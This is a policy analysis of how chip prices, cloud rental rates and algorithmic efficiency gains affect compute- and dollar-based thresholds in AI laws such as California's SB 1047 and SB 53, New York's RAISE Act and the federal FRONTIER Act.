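| 16-bit instead of 8-bit numbers | $54 million |
| Utilisation of 20% | $54 million |
| Utilisation of 70% | $15 million |
| Computing equipment lasts 3 years | $41 million |
| Computing equipment lasts 7 years | $22 million |

All of these are well under the $100 million, at market prices, that SB 1047 paired with the same number of operations.

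The right lifespan to assume for a chip depends on what its owner does with it as it ages. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the release of the last frontier model trained on it. After that, the chip can still run models or train smaller ones, so a company can justify assuming a longer life in its accounts.

Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip loses value at the rate at which better hardware appears, about 28% in the first year, rather than choosing a lifespan for it. They then count the value lost during a training run as part of the run's cost. Under this method, faster progress makes existing chips more expensive to use because they become obsolete sooner. The hardware that trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, but the training run used up only about $40 million in hardware value and energy. A $100 million threshold would therefore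 cover GPT-4 if "cost" meant the purchase price of the hardware, but not if it meant the hardware value and energy used up in training.

The trend in chip prices is a good guide to the cost of a run only if power and buildings also get cheaper per operation, and so far they have. Chips have become more energy-efficient about as fast as they have become more cost-effective, so a dollar's worth of chips still needs about as much power as before. The yearly cost per megawatt was $10.8 million in Epoch AI's earlier model, which used H100 chips, and is $8.5 million in its current one, which uses B200s. Since a B200 does about 1.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt as an H100, the cost per operation fell by nearly half between the two models. Some of that drop reflects a larger site and updated inputs.

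### Prices paid, markups and shortages

Most AI chips have no public price, so every estimate relies on reports of what buyers paid. For the H100, the price-performance series uses a price of $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's sales data from January 2026 use $25,000 throughout, and Epoch's overview gives a release price of $34,000. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's partners charged $30,000 to $40,000 at the peak of demand.

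The table below shows how these choices affect the trend. Each row after the first is a refit of the same twelve quarters of Epoch AI's data with one or two changes.

| Version of the series | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| As published | 49% |
| Nvidia's main chips only | 48% |
| H100 at a constant $25,000 | 42% |
| B300 at its 8-bit speed | 40% |
| H100 at $25,000 and B300 at its 8-bit speed | 34% |

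The last result is just below the published confidence interval. That interval reflects how far the quarterly figures scatter around the trend and doesn't account for errors in the prices and speeds.

Leaving out in-house chips, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, hardly changes the growth rate, but these chips make a large difference to what their owners pay for computation. Google's TPU v6e performs about 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's B300. This comparison favors Google's chip because it uses the price Google pays its suppliers, which is lower than an outside customer would pay, while the B300's price includes Nvidia's profit. A law based on each developer's own costs would therefore count a training run by Google as much less expensive than an identical run by a competitor that bought Nvidia chips.

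Nvidia's profit is large enough to affect the trend by itself. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the chip's gross margin at about 80%, and SemiAnalysis put the H100's above 85%. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips inside larger systems, so its actual margins are probably lower. An analyst at Raymond James, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimated that an H100 cost $3,100 to make and a B200 about $6,000. On those figures, the cost of producing a unit of 8-bit speed fell by about a quarter from the H100 to the B200, while the price fell by about half. More than half of the improvement therefore came from a smaller markup. Nvidia could cut its markup further if competition forced it to, or raise it again if chips became scarce.

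Chips have been scarce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a shortage of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, from late 2024 to early 2025. Memory then became the bottleneck, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to last through 2027. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while the processor stayed at 13 to 14%. Because memory makes up most of the component cost, making transistors smaller does little to reduce the cost of the chip.

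Even so, buyers got 91% more performance per dollar in 2025 than in 2024, because Blackwell arrived during the shortage. The data could miss some of the shortage's effect, since they give every chip except the H100 a single price for its whole time on sale.

The series has no figures for 2026 yet. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives a rough indication for Nvidia's next generation. A typical site in Epoch AI's data costs about $44 billion per gigawatt. If a gigawatt of chips costs nearly the same as before, the saving per operation will depend mainly on how much more computation the new chips do per watt. Computation per watt has improved by roughly 40% a year in leading chips.

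## Cloud rental prices and what a dollar threshold covers

A developer with its own large data centre of Nvidia B200 chips could perform 10^26 operations for about $27 million. SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, would instead have priced training at what the same computation would cost to rent. Rents don't always fall when chip prices do. The typical one-year rent for Nvidia's H100 fell 44% between early 2023 and October 2025, then rose 38% in five months. A dollar threshold calculated from rents can therefore stop covering models for two years and then cover them again, even though the law and the chips stay the same.

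### The wording of the cost tests

SB 1047's $100 million condition required developers to calculate the cost of training from "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", according to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Developers made this calculation themselves, and it only had to be reasonable. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the separate $10 million condition on fine-tuned versions used prices at the start of fine-tuning.

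The dollar condition was a late addition. An earlier draft of SB 1047 covered any model trained with 10^26 operations, or expected to be about as capable as a model trained with that many operations in 2024. Zvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* explains that an amendment dropped the second option and added the $100 million condition, adjusted yearly for inflation. The dropped clause would have been hard to apply, but it was the only part of the definition that accounted for better algorithms. The dollar condition would have narrowed the rule as computation got cheaper. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a state agency could have changed the compute figures starting in 2027, but not the dollar figures.

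The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined compute cost in much the same way, using average US cloud prices at the start of training, and applied it to the final training run. The text published by the New York State Senate set a $5 million threshold for distilled models, with no minimum number of operations.

The $5 million figure would have brought in few small companies, because the Act's duties fell on large developers. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), these were developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on computation to train such models. A start-up that spent $6 million on its only distilled model would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. The $5 million figure mattered mainly for companies already above $100 million that went on to make a cheap distilled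 model.

### From $100 million to an hourly rent

Whether a run costs $100 million depends on how many chip-hours it takes and what an hour costs. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation, an hour of its time provides:

989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.42 × 10^18 operations

A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, which cost $140 million at $2 an hour. If a rule covers only models that exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million, the dollar condition exempts models above the compute threshold only when rent is below $1.42 an hour. At $1 an hour, a developer could perform 1.42 × 10^26 operations before the rule applied.

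The break-even rent depends on the chip, the number format and the utilisation.

| Chip and format | Utilisation | Chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Break-even rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | 70 million | $1.42 |
| H100, 16-bit | 30% | 94 million | $1.07 |
| H100, 8-bit | 40% | 35 million | $2.85 |
| B200, 16-bit | 40% | 31 million | $3.24 |
| B200, 8-bit | 40% | 15 million | $6.48 |

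The B200 rows assume 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, though the chip runs about 10% faster in Nvidia's rack-sized systems. Alpha One Index's *AI Infrastructure Index* lists 4,500 trillion for the B200 and 989 trillion for the H100, but the two figures aren't comparable because the B200 figure almost certainly assumes sparsity, a way of skipping zeros that doubles a chip's rated speed and that developers rarely use in training. The same list gives the H200 twice the speed of the H100, although both have the same processor. A developer who used the 4,500 figure would estimate its training run at half the cost.

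The 8-bit rows are probably optimistic, at least for the H100. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 largely with 8-bit numbers, on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a short piece of text), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The main run used 2.66 million chip-hours, so each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations a second, which is 35% of its 16-bit peak and 17% of its 8-bit peak. At that speed the break-even rent is $1.23, close to the figures in the 16-bit rows.

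By the same arithmetic, SB 1047's $10 million condition for fine-tuned models was redundant. The bill also required 3 × 10^25 operations, which take 21 million H100-hours at 16-bit precision and would cost less than $10 million only if rents fell below 47 cents an hour.

### What an hour has cost since 2023

Cloud companies that rent out chips charge on-demand customers a posted price and let them stop at any time. Spot customers get spare capacity at a price that moves with demand, and contract customers commit for months or years at a privately negotiated price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) estimates contract prices from a monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers, and checks the estimates against actual transactions. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that combines that survey with prices collected from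 cloud companies and marketplaces, and gives the largest clouds more weight.

The table gives hourly H100 prices. The ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, and the last column applies the 16-bit, 40% conversion to the contract prices.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract | 10^26 FLOP on a one-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | $2.70–3.40 | $190–239 million |
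| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 | $186–232 million |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 | $154–176 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 | $133–147 million |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 | $126–147 million |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 | $102–137 million |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 | $105–144 million |
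| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 | $140–190 million |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 | $147–190 million |

On these assumptions, the dollar condition came close to taking effect in late 2025. A quarter of one-year contracts cost less than $1.45 an hour, and some probably cost less than the break-even rent of $1.42. By March 2026 the middle of the range had returned to $2.35, its level in spring 2024, when the legislature was debating SB 1047.

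H100 rents rose as demand from AI agents and from image and video generation absorbed the spare capacity. Before late 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, most observers had expected rents to drop considerably as the newer Blackwell chips arrived. Memory prices also rose so sharply that server makers raised their own prices, and some cloud companies delayed new data centres. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September, and some were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years before. SemiAnalysis arranges some of these deals and sells the detailed data, so it has an interest in making the market look exciting, but other indexes also rose.

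The composite index slipped from $2.84 to $2.80 between October 2025 and March 2026, while contract prices rose 38%. Providers tend to leave posted prices unchanged for long periods and let the chips sell out, and they often adjust those prices only after the contract market has moved. An official who calculated "average market prices" from public price lists in March 2026 would have concluded that prices had barely changed.

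Indexes also differ on the price level. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) cites an index from the data company Silicon Data that fell from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. The SemiAnalysis composite was $3.34 that quarter. In mid-October 2026, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) compared an index of actual transactions at smaller AI-focused clouds, which was $2.74, with the median of 36 advertised rates, which was $3.53. A run of 10^26 operations would cost $192 million at the transaction price and $248 million at the median advertised rate.

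### The same run on a B200

Whether a training run on B200s crosses the threshold can depend on which rental price is used. The investor Tunguz reports that the B200's spot price on the Ornn Compute Price Index rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 about six weeks later. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, that increase raised the cost of 10^26 operations from $71 million to $153 million. A developer starting a run of that size in mid-April would have fallen under SB 1047's definition, but not one starting in early March.

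SemiAnalysis's composite index price for a B200 was $3.68 an hour in April, at which the run would cost $114 million. Some customers were paying Amazon $14 an hour for spot capacity, which would raise the cost to $432 million. If the developer used 8-bit numbers and still reached 40% utilisation, the run would cost $57 million at the composite price and $76 million at the Ornn spot price, both below the threshold.

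Spot prices are also unavailable to anyone renting on this scale. A run of 31 million chip-hours would occupy 10,000 B200s for about four months. In early 2026, half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked had no H100s or H200s left, and even 64 of those chips were hard to find. A developer that needs thousands of chips for months signs a contract, so contract prices are a better basis for a legal test, though they are the hardest for outsiders to observe.

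A futures market might provide a public reference price. Dina (2026) reported in August, in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, that the exchange operator CME planned to list futures on H100 and B200 rents from 5 October 2026. But Campbell later reported, in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, that CME would not have regulatory approval by then. Even with a futures price, a statute would have to specify which contract and chip to use.

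### Which price, which date and which costs

SB 1047's wording left developers several choices, each with more than one legally defensible answer. "Average market prices" could mean the posted prices of the largest clouds or the contract prices of all of them. In late 2023 the composite index was more than twice the typical one-year contract price, so the same H100 run cost about $465 million at the index price and $209 million at the contract price. A developer would also have had to decide whether to price the chip it used or a typical one. If it trained on in-house chips that no cloud rents out, it would have had to pick a substitute.

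Using prices from the start of training lets a developer tell in advance whether the rule will apply. An earlier version of the amendment referred to prices "at the time of training", which would have been hard to apply to a run lasting several months. But with a fixed date, a developer can reduce the calculated cost by starting when prices are low. At the middle of the contract range, 10^26 operations on H100s cost $119 million for a run that started in October 2025 and $165 million for one that started in March 2026.

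Rental prices overstate what training costs a company that owns its hardware. Epoch AI estimated the cost of leading training runs by multiplying their chip-hours by historical rental prices. On average, the results were about twice as high as estimates based on hardware depreciation and energy use. Stanford's 2024 AI Index used the rental method to estimate that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, compared with about $40 million under the ownership method. Costs grow at a similar rate under both methods, so the choice between them affects how high a dollar threshold effectively is much more than how quickly that changes.

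DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of how much a model's reported cost depends on which expenses are counted. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours for the main run and the later stages of training. At an assumed $2 an hour, this comes to $5.576 million. The assumption was fair, since one-year H100 contracts cost $1.90 to $2.10 an hour that quarter. DeepSeek said the figure left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data, but many news reports treated it as the cost of developing the model.

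| Way of costing DeepSeek-V3 | Cost |
|---|---|
| Final training, at DeepSeek's $2 an hour | $5.6 million |
| Final training, at the H100 composite price for late 2024 | $10.9 million |
| Final training, at the middle one-year contract price for October 2025 | $4.7 million |
| Buying the 2,048 chips, at about $30,000 each | $61 million |

None of these figures would have brought V3 under SB 1047, because training it took only about a thirtieth of 10^26 operations. If a regulator had judged V3 a distilled model, its training cost would have exceeded New York's $5 million threshold for such models at any rental price above $1.79 an hour. That includes late-2024 contract prices but not the typical price a year later.

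DeepSeek built its reasoning model, R1, by training V3 further, and later put the cost of that extra training at $294,000. Counting only that stage would make R1 one of the cheapest capable models ever made, but including the base model would bring its cost to about $6 million. A developer could therefore try to avoid a cost threshold by splitting its training into stages and presenting the early ones as research.

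Counting every development expense would close that gap but greatly increase the total. Cottier and colleagues found that chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars over the full development of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. Staff made up 29% to 49% of the total, so including them adds about 40% to 95% to the other costs. Counting salaries also requires rules for dividing researchers' time between models, and nobody knows the total until the work is finished. SB 1047 counted only the cost of the computing power used to train the model, which excluded data and salaries but left unclear whether failed runs and small-scale experiments counted. The narrow definition is more practical for a rule that has to apply before training ends, provided it includes every stage that contributed to the final model.

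### Testing the company instead of the run

A test of company size avoids most of these choices. Revenue appears in a company's accounts, so no one has to estimate rental prices or utilisation. SB 53's $500 million test counts the combined gross revenues of a developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year (text at Counsel Stack). Including affiliates stops a large company from avoiding the test by moving its training into a subsidiary with no sales. The amended RAISE Act uses the same figure and also exempts academic research by accredited colleges and universities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

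Basing the test on the previous year's revenue delays the heavier duties, which matters in an industry growing this fast. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion within about a quarter. A smaller company growing at that pace could pass $500 million early in one year and not take on the heavier duties until the next.

A more serious objection to a revenue-only test is that some well-funded laboratories sell nothing. Such a laboratory could train frontier models without having any obligations under the test. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had a product. The problem is milder under SB 53, because the laboratory would still have to meet the basic transparency requirements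 once it crossed 10^26 operations.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, is meant to fix this by combining compute, revenue and spending. Its lowest tier has no revenue condition, so any developer above the compute line must report incidents and publish basic information. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months must also publish a safety framework and have a yearly independent audit. The corresponding figures for the top tier are $5 billion and $10 billion, and the LessWrong post estimates that roughly five companies fall into it. An official could raise the thresholds by rule, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026).

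Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for company tests in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They propose regulating the largest frontier developers as companies, and suggest identifying them by their spending on AI research and development. They think much of the risk comes from what a company does outside any single training run, such as using unreleased models internally or failing to protect its research from theft. They also doubt that the size of a training run will remain a good guide to capability as developers get more from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer. Financial regulation is a precedent, since it puts extra duties on the largest banks as institutions.

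The argument for regulating companies by their AI spending is strong on internal use and security, where rules attached to individual models work poorly. It is weaker on small developers, because a spending threshold high enough to exempt start-ups would also exempt one that built a dangerous model cheaply. DeepSeek rented or owned enough hardware to train V3 at a cost far below $1 billion. The threshold could also cover companies whose AI research has little to do with frontier models, unless the law adds a compute or capability condition. "AI development spending" is also harder to audit than revenue, because the same chips can train models at night and serve customers during the day, and the company decides how to divide the cost.

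Spending tests also erode, because a fixed figure that once picked out a few leaders will cover more companies as budgets grow. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. $100 million equaled about twelve weeks of that spending in 2023 and less than a day of it by late 2026. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate growth in research spending if serving has grown faster.

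As prices fall, a company that stays below the dollar threshold gets more computation for the same money. At $3.68 an hour for a B200, $1 billion pays for about 9 × 10^26 operations at 16 bits and 40% utilisation. If spending were the only test, a developer could train a single model with almost nine times the computation set by California's compute threshold and remain outside the rule.

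## How much less compute the same capability needs each year

Prices determine how many operations a developer can afford, but the capability those operations produce depends on training methods and data, which have improved faster than chips. Most recent estimates imply that a given capability needs three to ten times less compute each year, though serious estimates run from below 2× to about 60×. The difference compounds over the life of a law. After three years, a capability that first took 10^26 operations would take 3.7 × 10^24 at threefold annual progress, or 10^23 at tenfold, which is the EU's indicative line for any general-purpose model.

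### Effective compute and how to estimate it

Let *F*ₜ be the least training compute that reaches a given capability with the methods of year *t*. Then:

- Algorithmic efficiency relative to year 0 is *e*ₜ = *F*₀ / *F*ₜ.
- Effective compute is still *C* × *e*ₜ for a run of *C* operations in year *t*.
- If efficiency rises from *e*₁ to *e*₂ over *n* years, the annual rate is *g* = (*e*₂ / *e*₁)^(1/*n*).

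Many studies give a halving time instead. If the compute needed halves every *H* months, then *g* = 2^(12/*H*), so with a halving time of eight months, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 each year. The word "algorithmic" is imprecise, because better training data also raises *e*.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates that effective compute grows about 10× a year. This combines growth of about 4× a year in the compute used for the largest training runs with gains from better algorithms.

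One way to estimate *e* is by experiment. A researcher trains a family of models of different sizes with the same methods and plots each one's prediction error, or loss, against its training compute. The points lie close to a curve:

*L* = *L*∞ + *A* × *C*^(−α)

Here *L*∞ is the loss that no amount of training removes, and α is how steeply the rest falls as compute grows. Newer methods give a lower curve. The efficiency gain is the horizontal distance between the two curves, or how many times more compute the old methods need to reach the same loss. The comparison is clean because the researcher controls everything else, but large runs are expensive, so most such experiments use tiny models.

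The alternative is to collect test scores, release dates and compute estimates for models that developers have already released. Suppose that ability rises by *k* for each unit of ln *C*, where *C* is training compute, and that ability at a fixed level of compute rises by Δ*b* each year. A year of progress then has the same effect as multiplying compute by exp(Δ*b* / *k*). This method covers the models that laws are about. But developers often keep their compute figures secret, and newer models tend to use more compute, so it is hard to separate the effect of added compute from that of other progress over time.

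### From image classifiers to language models

Hernandez and Brown made the first well-known estimate in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They measured the least compute that later methods needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. By 2019, matching it took 44 times less compute, which means the requirement halved every 16 months, or fell by about 1.7× a year. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) still uses this rate as its historical case. In 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a halving time of nine months for image classification, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

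In 2024, a team led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI extended the work to language models by fitting a statistical model to 231 of them from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Ho's *Algorithmic progress in language models* concludes that larger training runs still contributed more to progress than better methods did.

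The 2024 result became the standard figure, usually rounded to 3×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2× to 6×, based on a single 2024 study. Ho has since criticized the figure in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He writes that the statistical model assumed every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date, which is false. If the laboratories with the most compute also had the best methods, the model could attribute progress to the wrong cause. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate, or about 1.1× a year. Updated data also widened the confidence interval to between 1.5× and 64×.

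### Current estimates from benchmark scores

A single test is no use for measuring progress over many years, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

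score = σ(α(ability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and α here is a slope specific to each benchmark. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models tested on the benchmarks of both. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 at its high reasoning setting.

To estimate *k*, which measures how much extra compute raises a model's ability, Ho and colleagues needed models that differed in compute but not in methods. They had enough data for three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168. At fixed compute, the ability of leading models rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for the same ability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

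That figure depends on twelve Llama models.

| Family used to set *k* | *k* | Annual gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it. When they tracked the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to 9×.

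*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates a lower rate from a larger sample of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It measures capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Its regression separates the effect of compute from the effects of release period, developer and individual model, which addresses the false assumption in the 2024 study. Between the first and last periods in the data, progress shared by all developers had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5× a year. This rate excludes any improvement that a company kept to itself.

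Mertens and colleagues also found that two models from the same company can differ widely in efficiency, even after adjusting for their release dates. A model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. Some of that gap must reflect specialisation and luck on one test. Still, the full gap equals about three years of the progress shared across companies, so a compute threshold is an imprecise way to sort models by capability even on the day it takes effect.

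*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest estimates. It measures catch-up, which is how quickly the compute later developers need to reproduce a capability falls after someone first reaches it. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher identified the models that had reached the score with record low compute and fitted a line through them. The median rate was 16× a year and the weighted average was 57×.

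The rates at different scores ranged from 2× to almost 30,000× a year, and some lines were based on only two or three models. A critic on LessWrong called such results a sign that the method was unreliable. When Scher reran the analysis without Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models the critic considered wasteful, the average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Overall, he expects 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. The critic disagreed less with the rate than with the evidence for it, and when asked for a prediction, expected the compute needed for a high score to fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026.

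Catch-up is the more relevant measure for a regulator worried that a known dangerous capability will reappear below a threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3× to 60× a year and concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that eventually the necessary hardware would be too small to monitor.

Other estimates fall between these. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put the rate at 3× a year, with an interval of 2× to 40×. A simple comparison of two OpenAI models implies 2× to 5× a year. The 2025 model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but scores far higher on a test of general knowledge. Ho's best guess, allowing for all stages of training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though he says the number might change from day to day.

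### Why large runs may gain more

All these rates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found it badly wrong for the most important method of the past decade.

They began by removing improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach a set loss. Most removals raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The individual gains multiply to 21.7×, but the combined gain was only 7.9× because the improvements partly overlap. Both figures are far below the 22,000× that the 2024 study had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

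Gundlach and colleagues then trained two kinds of model at a range of sizes. One was the LSTM, which processes text one token after another and was a standard design before 2017. The other was the Transformer, which replaced it. At a modest level of performance the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, and at a better level 29 times less. Its loss falls more steeply as compute grows, so the curves move apart. If the old and new curves have exponents α₁ and α₂, and a developer trains with *C* operations using the new method, the gain is:

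gain = constant × *C*^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

The last term is 1 when the old and new curves have equal exponents, so the gain is the same at every scale. If the new curve is steeper, the gain grows with the size of the training run, even without further inventions.

Extending the curves to about 10^22 operations, a typical size for notable models in 2023, gives the following breakdown.

| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Saving in compute |
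|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× |
| All the improvements that work equally at every scale | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The middle row shows the effect of a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. They had followed a 2020 rule that favoured larger models, but in 2022 DeepMind showed that both should grow equally. The gain from this change also grows with scale. Measured in logarithms, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total gain, which works out at 2.1× a year. For a run of only 10^16 operations, progress over the same period may have been as little as 20×, or about 1.3× a year, which is slower than the improvement in hardware.

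There is good evidence that efficiency gains depend on scale, but the exact figures are uncertain. The models in the experiments had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers roughly five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs and acknowledge that better tuning could narrow the gap. The legal thresholds are another thousand to ten thousand times above 10^22 FLOP, and nobody has published a comparable experiment at that scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists efficiency estimates at several scales among the data researchers most need, because multiplying compute by a single efficiency figure is valid only if that figure holds at every scale.

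The measured rate of improvement also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the model for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant 2× relative to ordinary Transformers, a growth rate of zero. Legislators adopted every threshold now in force after Transformers had become standard. The largest gain in the table therefore came before those laws, and a long-run average that includes it is a poor guide to how fast the thresholds will erode.

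Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows how two reasonable calculations can give different rates for the same year. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the second model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26, so the gain appears to be about 3.3×. But if the company had used its 2026 methods with only 10^25 operations, matching that smaller model with 2025 methods might have taken 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5× at constant compute.

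Davidson asks whether AI systems could rapidly improve their own software while hardware stays fixed. He thinks scale dependence makes this only slightly less likely, because companies probably compare their methods every few months, and training runs do not grow much in that time. A legal threshold also stays at one level of compute, so the second calculation is the right one for estimating how capable models just below it have become. Outside estimates that compare models several years apart are more prone to the bias than a company's internal estimates.

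A developer training with close to 10^25 or 10^26 operations is large enough to get most of the benefit of methods that save more compute at larger scales. A single annual rate overstates the gains for much smaller companies. In another of Davidson's hypothetical examples, a mixture-of-experts design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 4 at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 at 10^20. A regulator who applied the larger saving to every developer would expect small laboratories to reach dangerous capabilities sooner than better architectures alone would allow.

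Yet small models have improved very quickly. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold among major developers over their two and a half years of data, and close to 8,000-fold when they included smaller ones. Gundlach and colleagues found slow progress at small scales, but their experiments compared architectures and training recipes on similar text, while benchmark scores also reflect better data, fine-tuning and learning from the output of larger models. Small developers appear to have gained mostly from these additional methods. Some of these methods require an existing larger model, so they help developers who are catching up more than those who are first to reach a capability.

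Scale dependence also means the rate may not continue if training runs stop growing. Whitfill and colleagues account for this in their forecast by treating algorithmic progress as partly the result of investment in compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. But their data end in March 2025, and early in 2026 Ho of Epoch AI observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

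### Data, post-training and the choice of test

Ho suspects that better data accounts for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at 10× a year the second should be about a million times as efficient. Their designs are not different enough to explain that. But developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered and partly synthetic text, and now spend billions of dollars on data. Gundlach and colleagues did not test data themselves, but they cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although the makers of one newer dataset reported a tenfold gain. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach reports that the rate was even lower, about 1.6× a year, when they held both data and model size fixed.

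Better algorithms and better data have much the same effect on a threshold, since both allow capable models to fall below it. The source of the gain does affect who can copy it. Anyone can use a published method, but a private dataset may cost more than the training run.

Post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training run, can bias the estimate in either direction. The 2024 study left it out and so missed a growing source of improvement. Newer studies use test scores that include its benefits, but few developers publish how much compute it takes. If a study omits some of that compute, the model looks more efficient than it is.

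Test scores can exaggerate progress because developers can tune models to popular benchmarks and test questions can leak into training data. Estimates also depend on the subject tested. When Mertens and colleagues replaced MMLU-Pro with difficult mathematics problems, their estimate of shared progress over the same period rose from 7.5× to 11×.

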